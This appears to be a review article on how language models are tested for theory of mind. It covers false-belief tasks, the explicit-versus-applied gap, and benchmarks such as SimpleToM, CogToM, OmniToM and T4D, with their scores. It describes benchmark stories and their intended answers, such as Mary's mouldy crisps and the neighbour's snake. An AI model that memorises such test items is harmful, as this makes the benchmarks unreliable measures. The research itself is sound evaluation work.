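# Applied theory-of-mind tests for language models: inferring mental states, predicting behaviour and judging actions

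## Theory of mind and what false-belief tests leave out

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, and to use them to understand what others do. Someone uses it, for example, when they see a friend pat their coat pockets at the front door and conclude that the friend wants their keys and does not know where they are. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and theory of mind soon became a central subject of research on child development. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same ability, mostly by giving them short stories and asking about the characters.

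*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts existing theory-of-mind tests with a scheme that Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues drew up in 2020 from studies of young children. Its seven categories of mental state are beliefs, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear), desires, intentions, emotions and non-literal communication, which includes irony, white lies and faux pas. A belief may be about where a thing is, what a container holds, what an object is, or what a third person believes. Research has concentrated on beliefs, and above all on the false-belief task.

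### Sally's marble and the Smarties box

In a false-belief task, a character believes something untrue, and the test-taker must answer from that belief rather than the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first in 1983. The best-known version is the Sally–Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket. Experimenters usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the test-taker followed the story. Psychologists call this design "unexpected transfer".

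The Smarties task, from a 1987 paper by Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer, is an "unexpected contents" test of false belief. A child opens a Smarties box and finds a pencil instead of sweets. The experimenter then asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think the box contains. The correct answer is "sweets". A child who answers "a pencil" has reported what is in the box, not what the other child would believe.

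Both designs depend on the character's belief being false. If Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box, and a test-taker who ignored Sally and reported the marble's location would give the same answer as one who had reasoned about her mind. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) give this reason for limiting *SimpleToM*, their test for language models, to stories in which the character is mistaken or uninformed.

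Most people over the age of four or five pass the false-belief test, but the test is narrow. "Where will Sally look?" is a question about behaviour, yet answering it takes almost nothing beyond knowing her belief, because she will look where she thinks the marble is. The story also leaves out details that could make other answers plausible. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, make this point with Wimmer and Perner's original character, Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. Maxi could reasonably expect to find it in the green cupboard if he knew that his mother liked to keep food there. Readers settle on the blue one because the storyteller has left out everything that would point elsewhere. In ordinary life, people usually have to narrow down the plausible thoughts for themselves. Apperly,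 Devine and Butterfill argue that decades of research on whether people have the concept of belief have not produced a theory of how people use it.

### Language models and the false-belief task

Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of task to eleven language models, in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children (Hu, Sosa and Ullman 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). To reduce the risk that the models might have seen the stories in training, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new ones (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then ran a wider set of tests, in which GPT-4 matched or exceeded human participants on false beliefs, indirect requests and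 misdirection. Their items came largely from earlier publications, so memorisation is a greater concern for their results.

Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to such tests could make models fail them. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside, reads the label, and so believes that the bag contains chocolate. Models got this right. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, so that Sam can see the popcorn and has no reason to trust the label, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. The model's answer matched the label in both versions, but was correct only in the first.

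How much this shows about theory of mind is open to dispute. When Strachan's group gave altered stories of this sort to people, people did worse on them too, though models did worse still. Keller and Eisenmann also cite a 2025 analysis by Pi and colleagues, who traced many of the models' errors to a failure to work out what transparency implies. Many of these errors disappeared when the story stated the implication. This is only a partial defence of the models, because a large part of what a theory of mind is for is inferring from "the bag is transparent" that "Sam sees the popcorn", and from that that "Sam knows what is in it". The revised story supplies the first of these inferences.

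By late 2026, language models have little difficulty with the standard tasks. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, take this success as given and study how two open models of modest size achieve it. Models have done much worse on harder stories. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that varies who enters, who leaves, who tells whom what and which objects move, and searches for combinations that a model gets wrong. On those stories GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Because the items were picked for their difficulty, the scores are a poor guide to average performance, and both models date from 2024. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but remain brittle when the format changes slightly. It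 adds that a model which correctly predicts another agent's behaviour in words does not always act on the prediction (the difference between literal and functional theory of mind). *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which models and people played economic games, gives a similar account of earlier work, in which models performed at or above human level on story tasks but failed on simple modifications of them. We therefore learn little about a current model from a pass on Sally–Anne. It is harder to judge how brittle the newest models are, since much of the evidence comes from older ones.

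### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

Clinical psychologists found another limit of such tests. Some children pass the laboratory tasks but still make mistakes in social situations, and no amount of variation in the stories would expose this problem.

Hutchins, Prelock and colleagues (2016) named this pattern in *Explicit vs. applied theory of mind competence*, and later work on language models adopted the name. The study compared typically developing males with age-matched males who had autism or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It measured explicit theory of mind with laboratory tasks and applied theory of mind with an instrument closer to everyday life. The typically developing group scored near the ceiling on both measures and the autistic group near the floor on both. The ADHD group scored high on the explicit measure and low on the applied one. Hutchins and colleagues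 concluded that children with ADHD can work out what the character in a laboratory task thinks but do not apply this competence in real life. Some of the gap could come from differences between the two instruments, though the typically developing group's high scores on both suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the results of explicit and applied theory of mind collectively*, distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is conceptual knowledge about others' mental states, from applied theory of mind, which is the ability to use that knowledge in real-life contexts. They found that autistic children with the same applied score could have several different explicit scores. A child who does badly in practice may not grasp what others think, or may grasp it and fail to use it, and a therapist cannot tell which from the applied score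 alone. Lee and colleagues therefore chose cut-off scores to identify children whose explicit theory of mind is stronger or weaker than their applied theory of mind.

The distinction must be adapted slightly for language models, since a model answering questions about a story has no real-life context to act in. For a model, explicit theory of mind means correctly stating what someone knows, believes, wants or feels when asked directly. Applied theory of mind means using an inferred mental state for a further task, such as predicting or judging behaviour, without being prompted to consider it. The same difficulty that Lee and colleagues describe applies here, because we cannot tell from a wrong prediction whether the model inferred the character's mental state incorrectly or inferred it correctly but did not use it in the answer.

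The psychologist Ian Apperly divides theory of mind into three stages: inferring a mental state, storing it, and using it to explain, predict or interpret behaviour. A failure at any stage produces the same wrong answer. The director task shows that the last stage does not follow automatically from the first two, even in adults.

In this task, a participant looks at a set of shelves from one side while a "director" stands on the other. Barriers block the director's view of some of the slots. The director might say "Click on the largest blue mug" when there are three blue mugs and only the participant can see the largest. The director cannot mean that mug, so the participant should choose the largest one they can both see. Choosing the hidden mug is an egocentric error.

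Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, tested thirty adults on an online version of the task. They got 16.7% of the critical trials wrong, nearly always by clicking on the object that the director could not see. At the end, all thirty could correctly mark every slot hidden from the director, so they made these errors despite knowing what the director could see. Other participants, who saw no director and followed a rule that led to the same choices, erred on 3.9% of trials. Having to take the director's perspective therefore led to more errors than having to ignore certain slots did alone.

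Legg and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty is in working out the other person's view. A third group had to judge how colours would look to the director through red screens, which should be harder than judging whether an object is visible. This group made no more errors than the first (10.0%). Memory is also an unlikely cause, because participants can check the director's view in the picture whenever they need it. The remaining explanation is that participants have difficulty using the director's view once they have worked it out.

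*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) examined this third stage. Boaz Keysar and colleagues had earlier tried to make the director's ignorance more obvious by having participants hide an object in a bag themselves or swap places with the director in practice rounds, but neither helped. Wang and colleagues instead gave half of their participants a worked example of the whole chain of reasoning, from what the director can see to what the director must mean. Errors fell sharply, though some remained. In a second experiment, which tested parts of the advice separately, emphasising the use of the director's view had a significant effect, but emphasising the need to set aside one's own view did not.

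People, too, can know something about another person's mental state without using it, and the right prompt can narrow that gap. A similar gap in a language model therefore doesn't prove that its explicit answers reflect no understanding, though those answers aren't a reliable guide to what the model will do next. The comparison is limited because the adults in these studies were picking objects on a screen, and nobody asked them to judge a stranger's conduct.

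### Same answers, same computation?

An older objection is that the tests may not measure theory of mind at all. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. Gu and colleagues adopt two criteria from that review for a valid task. It must show that respondents can tell another's mental state from their own, and it must rule out lower-level processes, such as learned associations, as the explanation for success.

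False-belief tasks are designed to meet the first criterion. Whether they meet the second depends on the details of the story, and it is hard to meet when the system being tested was trained on enormous amounts of text. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model could answer "kitchen" because forks are usually in kitchens, without keeping track of Anne.

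Their larger argument concerns what people mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. Write *A* for an action someone observes, *M* for the mental state that people infer from it, and *f* for the mental process that takes them from one to the other, so that *M* = *f*(*A*). A model given the same action produces its own answer *M′* by its own process *f′*. Two questions then come apart:

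- Does the model give the answers people give (*M′* = *M*)? Hu and colleagues call this behaviour matching.
- Does it reach them by the same kind of process (*f′* = *f*)? This is computation matching.

Some researchers also claim that the shared process is itself theory-like. On this view, the mind has a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Each claim includes the one before it. Multiplication illustrates the difference between matching people's answers and sharing their process. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as people for every pair of numbers in the table, but it has not learned to multiply. Adding the problems it fails to the table will raise its scores without changing its method.

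This explains much of the disagreement over models. Kosinski and Strachan compared models' answers with human answers, and GPT-4 did well. Ullman tested how a model reaches its answers by making the bag transparent. If a model tracks what Sam can see, this change should alter its answer, but GPT-3.5's answer stayed the same. The two sets of results are compatible, since a system can match people on the standard stories using a method that fails on the altered ones.

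Hu and colleagues think that tests should target the computation, but they acknowledge that this is hard because it is unclear what it would mean for a neural network's activity to be "the same" as a psychologist's description of a thought process. Altered stories also add other demands, such as longer texts, more characters or more physical reasoning, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. They advise researchers to state these demands, add control conditions for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming that it is perfect.

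Sahin and colleagues studied the computation by looking inside the model. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, and examined its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They took each head's output on one story, substituted it into the model's processing of a matched story, and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads, in the middle layers, responds to whether a character's belief has diverged from the current state of the world. A later group retrieves the answer. Largely the same divergence heads are involved when the outdated item is a photograph taken before an object moved, or a copy of a Python list whose original has since changed.

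The overlap is causal as well as statistical. Sahin and colleagues extracted the signal for "diverged" from the photograph prompts and added it while the model read belief stories. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next words), compared with 20.9 for the signal from belief stories and 15.6 for the signal from code. On this evidence, the models get Sally's answer right by using a general mechanism for detecting that a record is out of date. In people, by contrast, brain imaging has linked false beliefs to a region that responds more strongly to them than to outdated photographs, though some researchers dispute that interpretation. Sahin and colleagues studied two models and a few simple story templates, and their work does not rule out further circuits specific to belief. They expect the pattern to carry over to other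 theory-of-mind tasks only where success depends on tracking this kind of divergence.

### Infer, predict, judge

An applied test still scores answers, so it cannot show whether *f′* equals *f*. Unlike a single false-belief question, though, it can check whether several answers that all depend on one inference agree.

In Gu and colleagues' standard two-sentence example, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the till. The reader knows about the mould but Mary doesn't, and the reader has to infer this information asymmetry from what people know about sealed cans and shops.

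The model must then infer Mary's mental state, predict her behaviour and judge her action. The first question is whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, which she is not. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and the correct answer is that she will pay. For the third, the model is told that Mary paid for the crisps and must judge whether that was reasonable. It was, because she had no way of knowing about the mould, but it would not have been if she had known.

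## Stories in which a character's knowledge must be inferred

Gu and colleagues give every SimpleToM story the same parts, and the story about Mary's mouldy crisps has nearly all of them. The first sentence states the "key information", an unexpected fact about an object, person or action (in Mary's story, the mould). In the second sentence, the main character does something ordinary with that object, unaware of the fact. Neither sentence mentions what the character knows.

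Each story comes with two possible next actions. The "unaware" action is what the character will probably do without knowing the fact (Mary pays), and the "aware" action is what the character would probably do if they knew it (she reports the mould). The story has to stop before either happens, so Mary walks to the till. Saying that she "buys" the can would give away her next action.

All three questions use these parts. The mental-state question repeats the key information word for word and asks for a yes or no answer. The behaviour question offers the two actions as options, and the judgement question states that the character took the unaware action. Since the story is the same for all three, a lower score on one question cannot be due to a harder story.

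Some stories need another character. In one, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The neighbour is the main character because they don't know about the snake. The unaware action is to offer to help Emily with the toolbox, and the aware action is to keep a safe distance and alert animal control.

### Everyday reasons for not knowing

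In the Sally-Anne test, Sally doesn't know where her marble is because somebody moved it while she was out of the room. Several earlier story sets for language models, including ToMi, Hi-ToM and OpenToM, also rely on somebody moving an object, so a model could do well on them by learning the pattern. Gu and colleagues started instead from ten everyday situations in which one person naturally knows less than another, or less than the reader. They drew partly on the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for "lemons", goods with hidden faults that buyers purchase because they lack information.

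| Situation | Example of what the character doesn't know | Stories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Food in a grocery shop | Poor storage has spoiled a carton of milk | 168 |
| Reused branded containers | A KFC bag has yoghurt in it | 164 |
| Containers for personal belongings | A school bag has a new toy in it | 142 |
| Products with false labels | The "organic" fruit is ordinary fruit | 139 |
| Healthcare products | A new drug has unreported suspected side effects | 130 |
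| Service businesses behind the scenes | The chef hasn't cleaned the wok for days | 119 |
| Second-hand goods | A fridge occasionally makes a loud noise | 99 |
| Unobserved wrongdoing | A pupil on another floor cheated in the exam | 87 |
| Locked devices and accounts | Someone has forgotten a utility bill | 62 |
| Hidden features of the body | A classmate has a scar on their stomach | 37 |

The background knowledge a model needs differs between situations. In the grocery stories, it must know that shoppers can't inspect sealed food before paying, and in the utility bill stories, it must know that people don't normally have access to each other's accounts. In the healthcare and false-label stories, someone also profits from the character's ignorance. OpenAI's o1-preview did worse on the mental-state question for false labels than for the other situations, perhaps because a shopper might well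 suspect that a fancy label is untrue.

Some of the ten situations count more than others towards a model's overall score because they have more stories. Groceries and the two kinds of container together make up 474 of the 1,147 stories, while hidden features of the body make up 37.

### Leaving out "sees" and "thinks"

Older story sets often state what a character perceives or believes. BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, contains phrases such as "Noor sees" and "Mei does not notice". OpenToM, from Hainiu Xu and colleagues in 2024, has "unknown to Amy" and "Amy thinks that".

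If Mary's story included the sentence "Mary does not notice the mould", a model could answer the mental-state question by matching "does not notice" with "not aware", which requires no knowledge of cans or supermarkets. Without that sentence, the model has to infer that a Pringles can is opaque, that shoppers don't open cans before paying, and that Mary therefore cannot have seen the mould. GPT-3.5 missed this kind of step when Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent.

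Gu and colleagues also object that explicitly stating what characters perceive makes stories odd. In one BigToM item, Cheng "does not notice the power outage" while using a projector to show a documentary.

The rule applies only to the main character's ignorance of the key information, so other mental words still appear in the stories. Emily's neighbour "sees" her carrying the toolbox, and the snake is "hidden" inside it, although the instructions to the story-writing models had banned the word "hidden". In one of the healthcare stories, a sports therapist "knows" that a cream contains a banned substance and promotes it to an athlete anyway. The reader must still infer whether the neighbour or the athlete knows the key information, though "hidden" comes close to giving the answer away.

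### Writing and filtering the stories

Language models wrote the stories and people checked them. For each situation, Gu and colleagues first wrote one example by hand, and a model then proposed ten sets of characters and objects, such as a man called John and a vacuum-sealed pack of smoked salmon. For each set, a model wrote three versions of the key information that differed in severity. In the example that came with the instructions, a bag of crisps contains mouldy crisps, a dead cockroach or several fried rats, and the bag looks the same to the shopper in all three versions.

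GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 1,200 stories in this way. Gu and colleagues then gave the best-rated ones as examples to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote another 2,400. The researchers instructed the models to avoid anything a careful person would spot, such as an expiry date or a leak, and to leave out the main character's thoughts and feelings.

The checkers were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A hundred people tried a qualifying round of five stories, and only 19 gave acceptable answers by a key that five of the authors had agreed on. Three workers then judged each of the 3,600 stories on four points:

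- Is the key information different from what one would normally expect?
- Is the main character unlikely to notice it?
- Is the unaware action likely only if the character doesn't know?
- Is the aware action likely only if the character does know?

A story was removed if any worker answered "no" on any point. This left 1,147 stories, about 32% of the total, and 3,441 questions. For each of the four story-writing models, 29% to 33% of stories remained.

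The question about normal expectations matters because someone who hasn't heard about the mould holds a false belief only if they assume that crisps in a shop are fine. If mouldy crisps were common, Mary would just be uncertain. The questions about the two actions tie each action to a state of knowledge, so the answer "report the mouldy crisps" can't be justified as something an uninformed shopper might also do.

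Workers could also answer "possibly" on the first two points, and the filter did not remove stories for that answer, so some of the remaining stories are less clear-cut than the phrase "all three agreed" suggests. Nobody asked the workers whether the character's action was reasonable. The answer key for the judgement question is instead based on the argument that it is reasonable to act normally when you have no way of knowing about a problem.

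### What the mental-state question measures

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. GPT-3.5 answered 36.5% of the mental-state questions correctly, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B scored 87% to 88%, GPT-4o 95.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97.9% and GPT-5, the newest model in the study, 98.5%.

The test depends on high scores here because they make it hard to attribute GPT-4o's 49.5% on the behaviour question to a failure to recognise that the character is unaware.

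The small models' scores are a reason for caution. Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3-mini, a far more capable model, scored 85.4%. The smallest of the three is unlikely to understand the stories best. Every character in SimpleToM is unaware, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" will score well even if it doesn't understand the stories.

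Even when a model answers correctly by inferring what the character knows, the result shows only that it can make this inference when asked. The question names the hidden fact and asks whether the character is aware of it, so the model doesn't have to work out which fact is relevant. It might not make the same inference unprompted.

The question also tests whether a model can recognise Mary's ignorance, not whether it can identify her false belief. In the Smarties task, the child has to say what someone else thinks is in the box. The corresponding question here would be what Mary thinks is in the can, and recognising that she is unaware of the mould does not answer it. The step from ignorance to belief is small in this story, because anyone who buys crisps expects ordinary crisps. It is larger when a person who lacks a fact could believe any of several things.

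### CogToM: a wider range of mental states

Awareness is also only one of many mental states. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares existing tests using Beaudoin's seven categories, which it divides into 36 abilities. By this count, SimpleToM covers six, all concerning perception, knowledge or belief. It doesn't test desires, emotions, irony or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

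CogToM covers all 36, using 46 tasks and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. Most tasks come from psychology. Each presents a short scene with one to five multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The research team wrote a few examples per task, and GPT-5.1 generated more for nearly all tasks. Pairs of trained graduate students then answered the questions independently, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

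One task adapts an experiment on toddlers. Ayaka tastes a carrot, some broccoli and a biscuit, likes only the broccoli, and asks for more. The model is told that it loves biscuits and dislikes broccoli, and must choose what to hand her. In another task, a performer uses a rain stick, a hollow tube of seeds that sounds like rain when turned over, in front of a blind person and a deaf person. The model must say what each thinks is happening. The blind person will probably think it is raining, and the deaf person will probably think they are watching a martial-arts display with a stick. This second task requires the model to supply the content of a false belief, which SimpleToM's mental-state question never does.

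Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, asking each question five times and reordering the options each time. The Llama 2 models averaged between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max exceeded 80%. Most results for emotion, desire and non-literal language fell between 80% and 95%. The median for perception was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Tong and colleagues see this as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easiest. The perception tasks are weak evidence for it. In one, a die with pictures on its faces sits on a table, and the model must work out which picture a person on the opposite side sees. In the other, it must rearrange four objects on a table as they would look from another seat. Both tasks require some grasp of the other person's viewpoint, but they mostly test geometry.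 Models were also told to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which makes this kind of problem harder.

The toddler task is a better example. The annotators agreed on every question, yet the models averaged only about 60%. That average includes some old and weak models, such as Qwen-7B-Chat, which scored 5%. But even GPT-5.1, which scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, scored only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model understands that what people know and do depends on what they have perceived. SimpleToM requires a similar inference, and GPT-5 was almost perfect on it. A high score on one set of stories about what characters could know does not guarantee a high score on another.

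Low scores on some of the other tasks may reflect unclear questions. Models averaged about 50% on the task that includes the rain stick, but the two annotators gave the same answer to only 71% of its questions, and the reviewer found faults in 28% of them. The procedure may also favour GPT-5.1, which drafted most of the questions and their answers. Where annotators disagreed with its answer, the reviewer revised or discarded the question, which could have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

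### OmniToM: writing out who believes what

CogToM covers more kinds of mental state, but it still scores a model on the option it picks. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, ask models to write down the characters' beliefs. Their opening example is a version of Sally–Anne. Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he should suppose that she, too, thinks it is in the box. A model may get this wrong and still correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, so a question about where he will look would not reveal the mistake.

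OmniToM takes 895 short stories from ToMBench, a 2024 test by Zhuang Chen and colleagues, and tests models on them in two stages. In the extraction stage, the model lists the facts of the story and then the beliefs of each character, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the labelling stage, it receives a ready-made list and labels every entry in seven ways:

- how many minds deep the belief goes (Bob's belief about Alice's belief is second-order)
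- whether it is true
- whether access to the information is private, shared or public
- whether the story states the belief or the reader must infer it
- what it is about, such as a location, an emotion or an intention
- how the character came by it, for instance by seeing, remembering or being told
- whether a special circumstance such as deception applies.

The reference lists contain 22,343 entries. About a third are facts of the story that aren't attributed to any character, though Bawatneh and colleagues call all the entries belief propositions.

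To score the extraction stage, GPT-5 compares the model's list with the reference list and decides which entries mean the same thing. Precision *P* is the share of the model's entries that match something in the reference list, and recall *R* is the share of reference entries that the model recovered. The score combines them:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In one story, Xiao Hong wants the bigger office that a colleague, Xiao Li, occupies. A model lists six entries and all of them match reference entries, so its precision *P* is 1. It omits one of the six reference entries, that the two are colleagues, so its recall *R* is 5/6 and *F*₁ is about 0.91.

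Actual scores were much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 61.6 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B came last with 37.2. Models were generally better at listing facts than at identifying who believed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5 on facts and 52.9 on characters' first-order beliefs, and Mistral-Small scored 86.1 and 42.3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy in the labelling stage, at 86%. Access to information was among the hardest labels, with scores between 56% and 75%. GPT-5 scored 67% on it, despite being almost perfect on SimpleToM's mental-state question. To label information as private, shared or public, a model must keep track of everyone in the story and apply someone else's categories, whereas SimpleToM's question is about one person and one fact.

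The extraction scores depend heavily on how Bawatneh and colleagues measured them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 72.9 against human-written lists for 21 trial stories. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-5 as the judge of which entries matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The ranking of models hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores. The measurement method may also explain part of the gap between scores for facts and beliefs, because the facts are in the text, but people could reasonably disagree about which of a character's many beliefs belong on the list.

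Bawatneh and colleagues also compared the extraction scores with the same models' answers to ToMBench's ordinary questions about the stories. Doing well at one task did not guarantee doing well at the other. Gemma-3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Other results showed the reverse, with some models answering every question about a story correctly but saying that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was away.

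## Predicting what the character will do

SimpleToM's behaviour question asks whether Mary will pay for the crisps or report the mould, without mentioning what she knows. To answer it by thinking about Mary, a model has to:

1. infer what she can know (the can is sealed and opaque, so she hasn't seen the mould)
2. combine this with what she wants (crisps she can eat, which she assumes are in the can)
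3. choose the action that someone with that belief and that desire would take (paying).

In terms of probabilities, the steps amount to a sum over everything that the character might believe:

P(action | evidence, desire) = Σ P(belief | evidence) × P(action | belief, desire)

Suppose a model estimates a 98% chance that Mary is unaware of the mould, a 99% chance that she pays if she is unaware, and a 5% chance that she pays if she knows. It should then predict that she pays with probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 97%. A model that answers as if Mary knew about the mould, as the reader does, would predict 5%.

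SimpleToM doesn't separately test whether a model understands what the character wants, but this seldom matters because it is safe to assume that people don't want mouldy food or venomous snakes.

### SimpleToM's behaviour scores

The table compares nine of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested. The gap is the mental-state score minus the behaviour score, in percentage points.

| Model | Mental-state question (%) | Behaviour question (%) | Gap |
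|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 39.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 23.5 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 11.5 |

Guessing would score 50% on the behaviour question. GPT-4o scored 49.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from that, but it probably wasn't guessing, because it did much better on some kinds of story than on others. GPT-3.5 was wrong 92% of the time, so it was certainly choosing the aware action systematically rather than guessing. That action often echoes the surprising fact in the story's first sentence ("report the mouldy crisps"), which may partly explain why models choose it. In the story about Emily's toolbox, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour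 would alert animal control, even though it correctly answered, when asked directly, that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

The scores don't rise steadily with newer models. GPT-5, from August 2025, did no better than Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, and o1 scored 25 points below its earlier trial version, o1-preview. People seem to find the questions much easier. Gu and colleagues collected one human answer per question for 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell far less from the mental-state questions to the behaviour questions than GPT-5's did, though the sample is small.

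Models predicted behaviour best in the healthcare stories, where they scored close to their results on the mental-state question. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert when a story involves health or drugs. But it isn't obvious why alertness would help. In the sports cream story, the correct prediction is that the athlete will buy the cream, which contains a banned substance, and a cautious model might instead predict that the athlete will avoid it. Another possible reason is that the therapist in this story knows about the substance and keeps quiet, which draws attention to the athlete's ignorance, whereas nobody in Mary's story knows about the mould. Researchers could test this with stories that differ only in whether a seller knows the fact.

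GPT-4o had particular trouble with stories involving bags, briefcases and other containers for personal belongings. In those stories, it most often recognised that the character was unaware but then predicted the wrong action. Other leading models did this in fewer than half of those stories.

No SimpleToM results have turned up for models released in 2026. The latest study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026), tested three fairly small open models. On the behaviour question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9%, Qwen-2.5-7B 50.7% and GPT-oss-20B 69.6%.

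These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Saxena and colleagues took the option the model rated more probable as its answer, whereas Gu and colleagues had the model write its answer. In the earlier study, Qwen-2.5-7B scored only 25.3% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.5%. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models. GPT-5's 64.4% is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

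### Why a predicted action is ambiguous

An action-only test scores the predicted or chosen action and includes no separate question about the character's mental state, so right and wrong answers are both hard to interpret.

A model can answer correctly by following a rule that has nothing to do with minds. The rule "people look where they left things" gives the right answer to the Sally–Anne question. It would fail if Sally had watched Anne move the marble, but only a test that includes such a story would reveal this. SimpleToM's behaviour question has a similar weakness. Its uninformed characters generally carry on as normal. For example, the shopper at the till pays, and the friendly neighbour offers to help. A model that assumed that people carry on with what they are doing could get nearly everything right without considering what anyone knows. Most of the tested models scored too low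 to have been following this rule, but it could explain a high score from a future model.

A model may answer wrongly because it fails to infer what Mary knows or fails to use that inference. It may also misjudge how shoppers behave, or answer what Mary should do instead of what she will do.

Two errors can even cancel out. Suppose a man takes an umbrella on a sunny day because he wrongly expects rain and wants to stay dry. A model that infers he knows it is sunny and wants shade would be wrong about both his belief and his desire, but would still correctly predict that he will take the umbrella.

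### T4D and BigToM: two designs from 2023

Two earlier tests dealt with parts of this problem. The models they tested are now more than three years old, so their scores are of historical interest, but the designs are still useful.

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Thinking for Doing (T4D), a test built from about 500 ToMi stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. In one story, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. An added sentence says that both men plan to use the suit soon. The ToMi question is where Owen will look for the suit. In T4D, the model must instead choose which character it would most want to help by providing information. The options are all the characters in the story and "none of the above". The correct answer is Owen,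 because he doesn't know the suit has been moved.

GPT-4 scored 93% on the ToMi questions and 50% on T4D, where guessing would score 26%. The larger of two PaLM 2 models from Google fell from 87% to 30%, and ChatGPT fell from 74% to 15%. People found T4D easy. When 20 people answered about 80 of its questions, at least 17 agreed on each question, and at least 19 agreed on more than 90% of them.

T4D on its own is an action-only test. The character who needs help is always the one who left before the object moved, so a model could answer correctly by choosing whoever left the room, without reasoning about beliefs. To find out why models failed, Zhou and colleagues added hints. Scores rose sharply when a hint supplied the missing inference ("Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard"). They also rose when a hint specified only that the information concerned an item's location. A hint that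 both containers were in the same room made little difference.

The location hint is the most revealing because it doesn't include what anyone believes. Models could evidently work out the belief but failed to identify it as relevant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right inference among the many that a story allows. Some of the difficulty may come from the question, which is vague about what kind of information the model could provide, though the human raters had no trouble with it.

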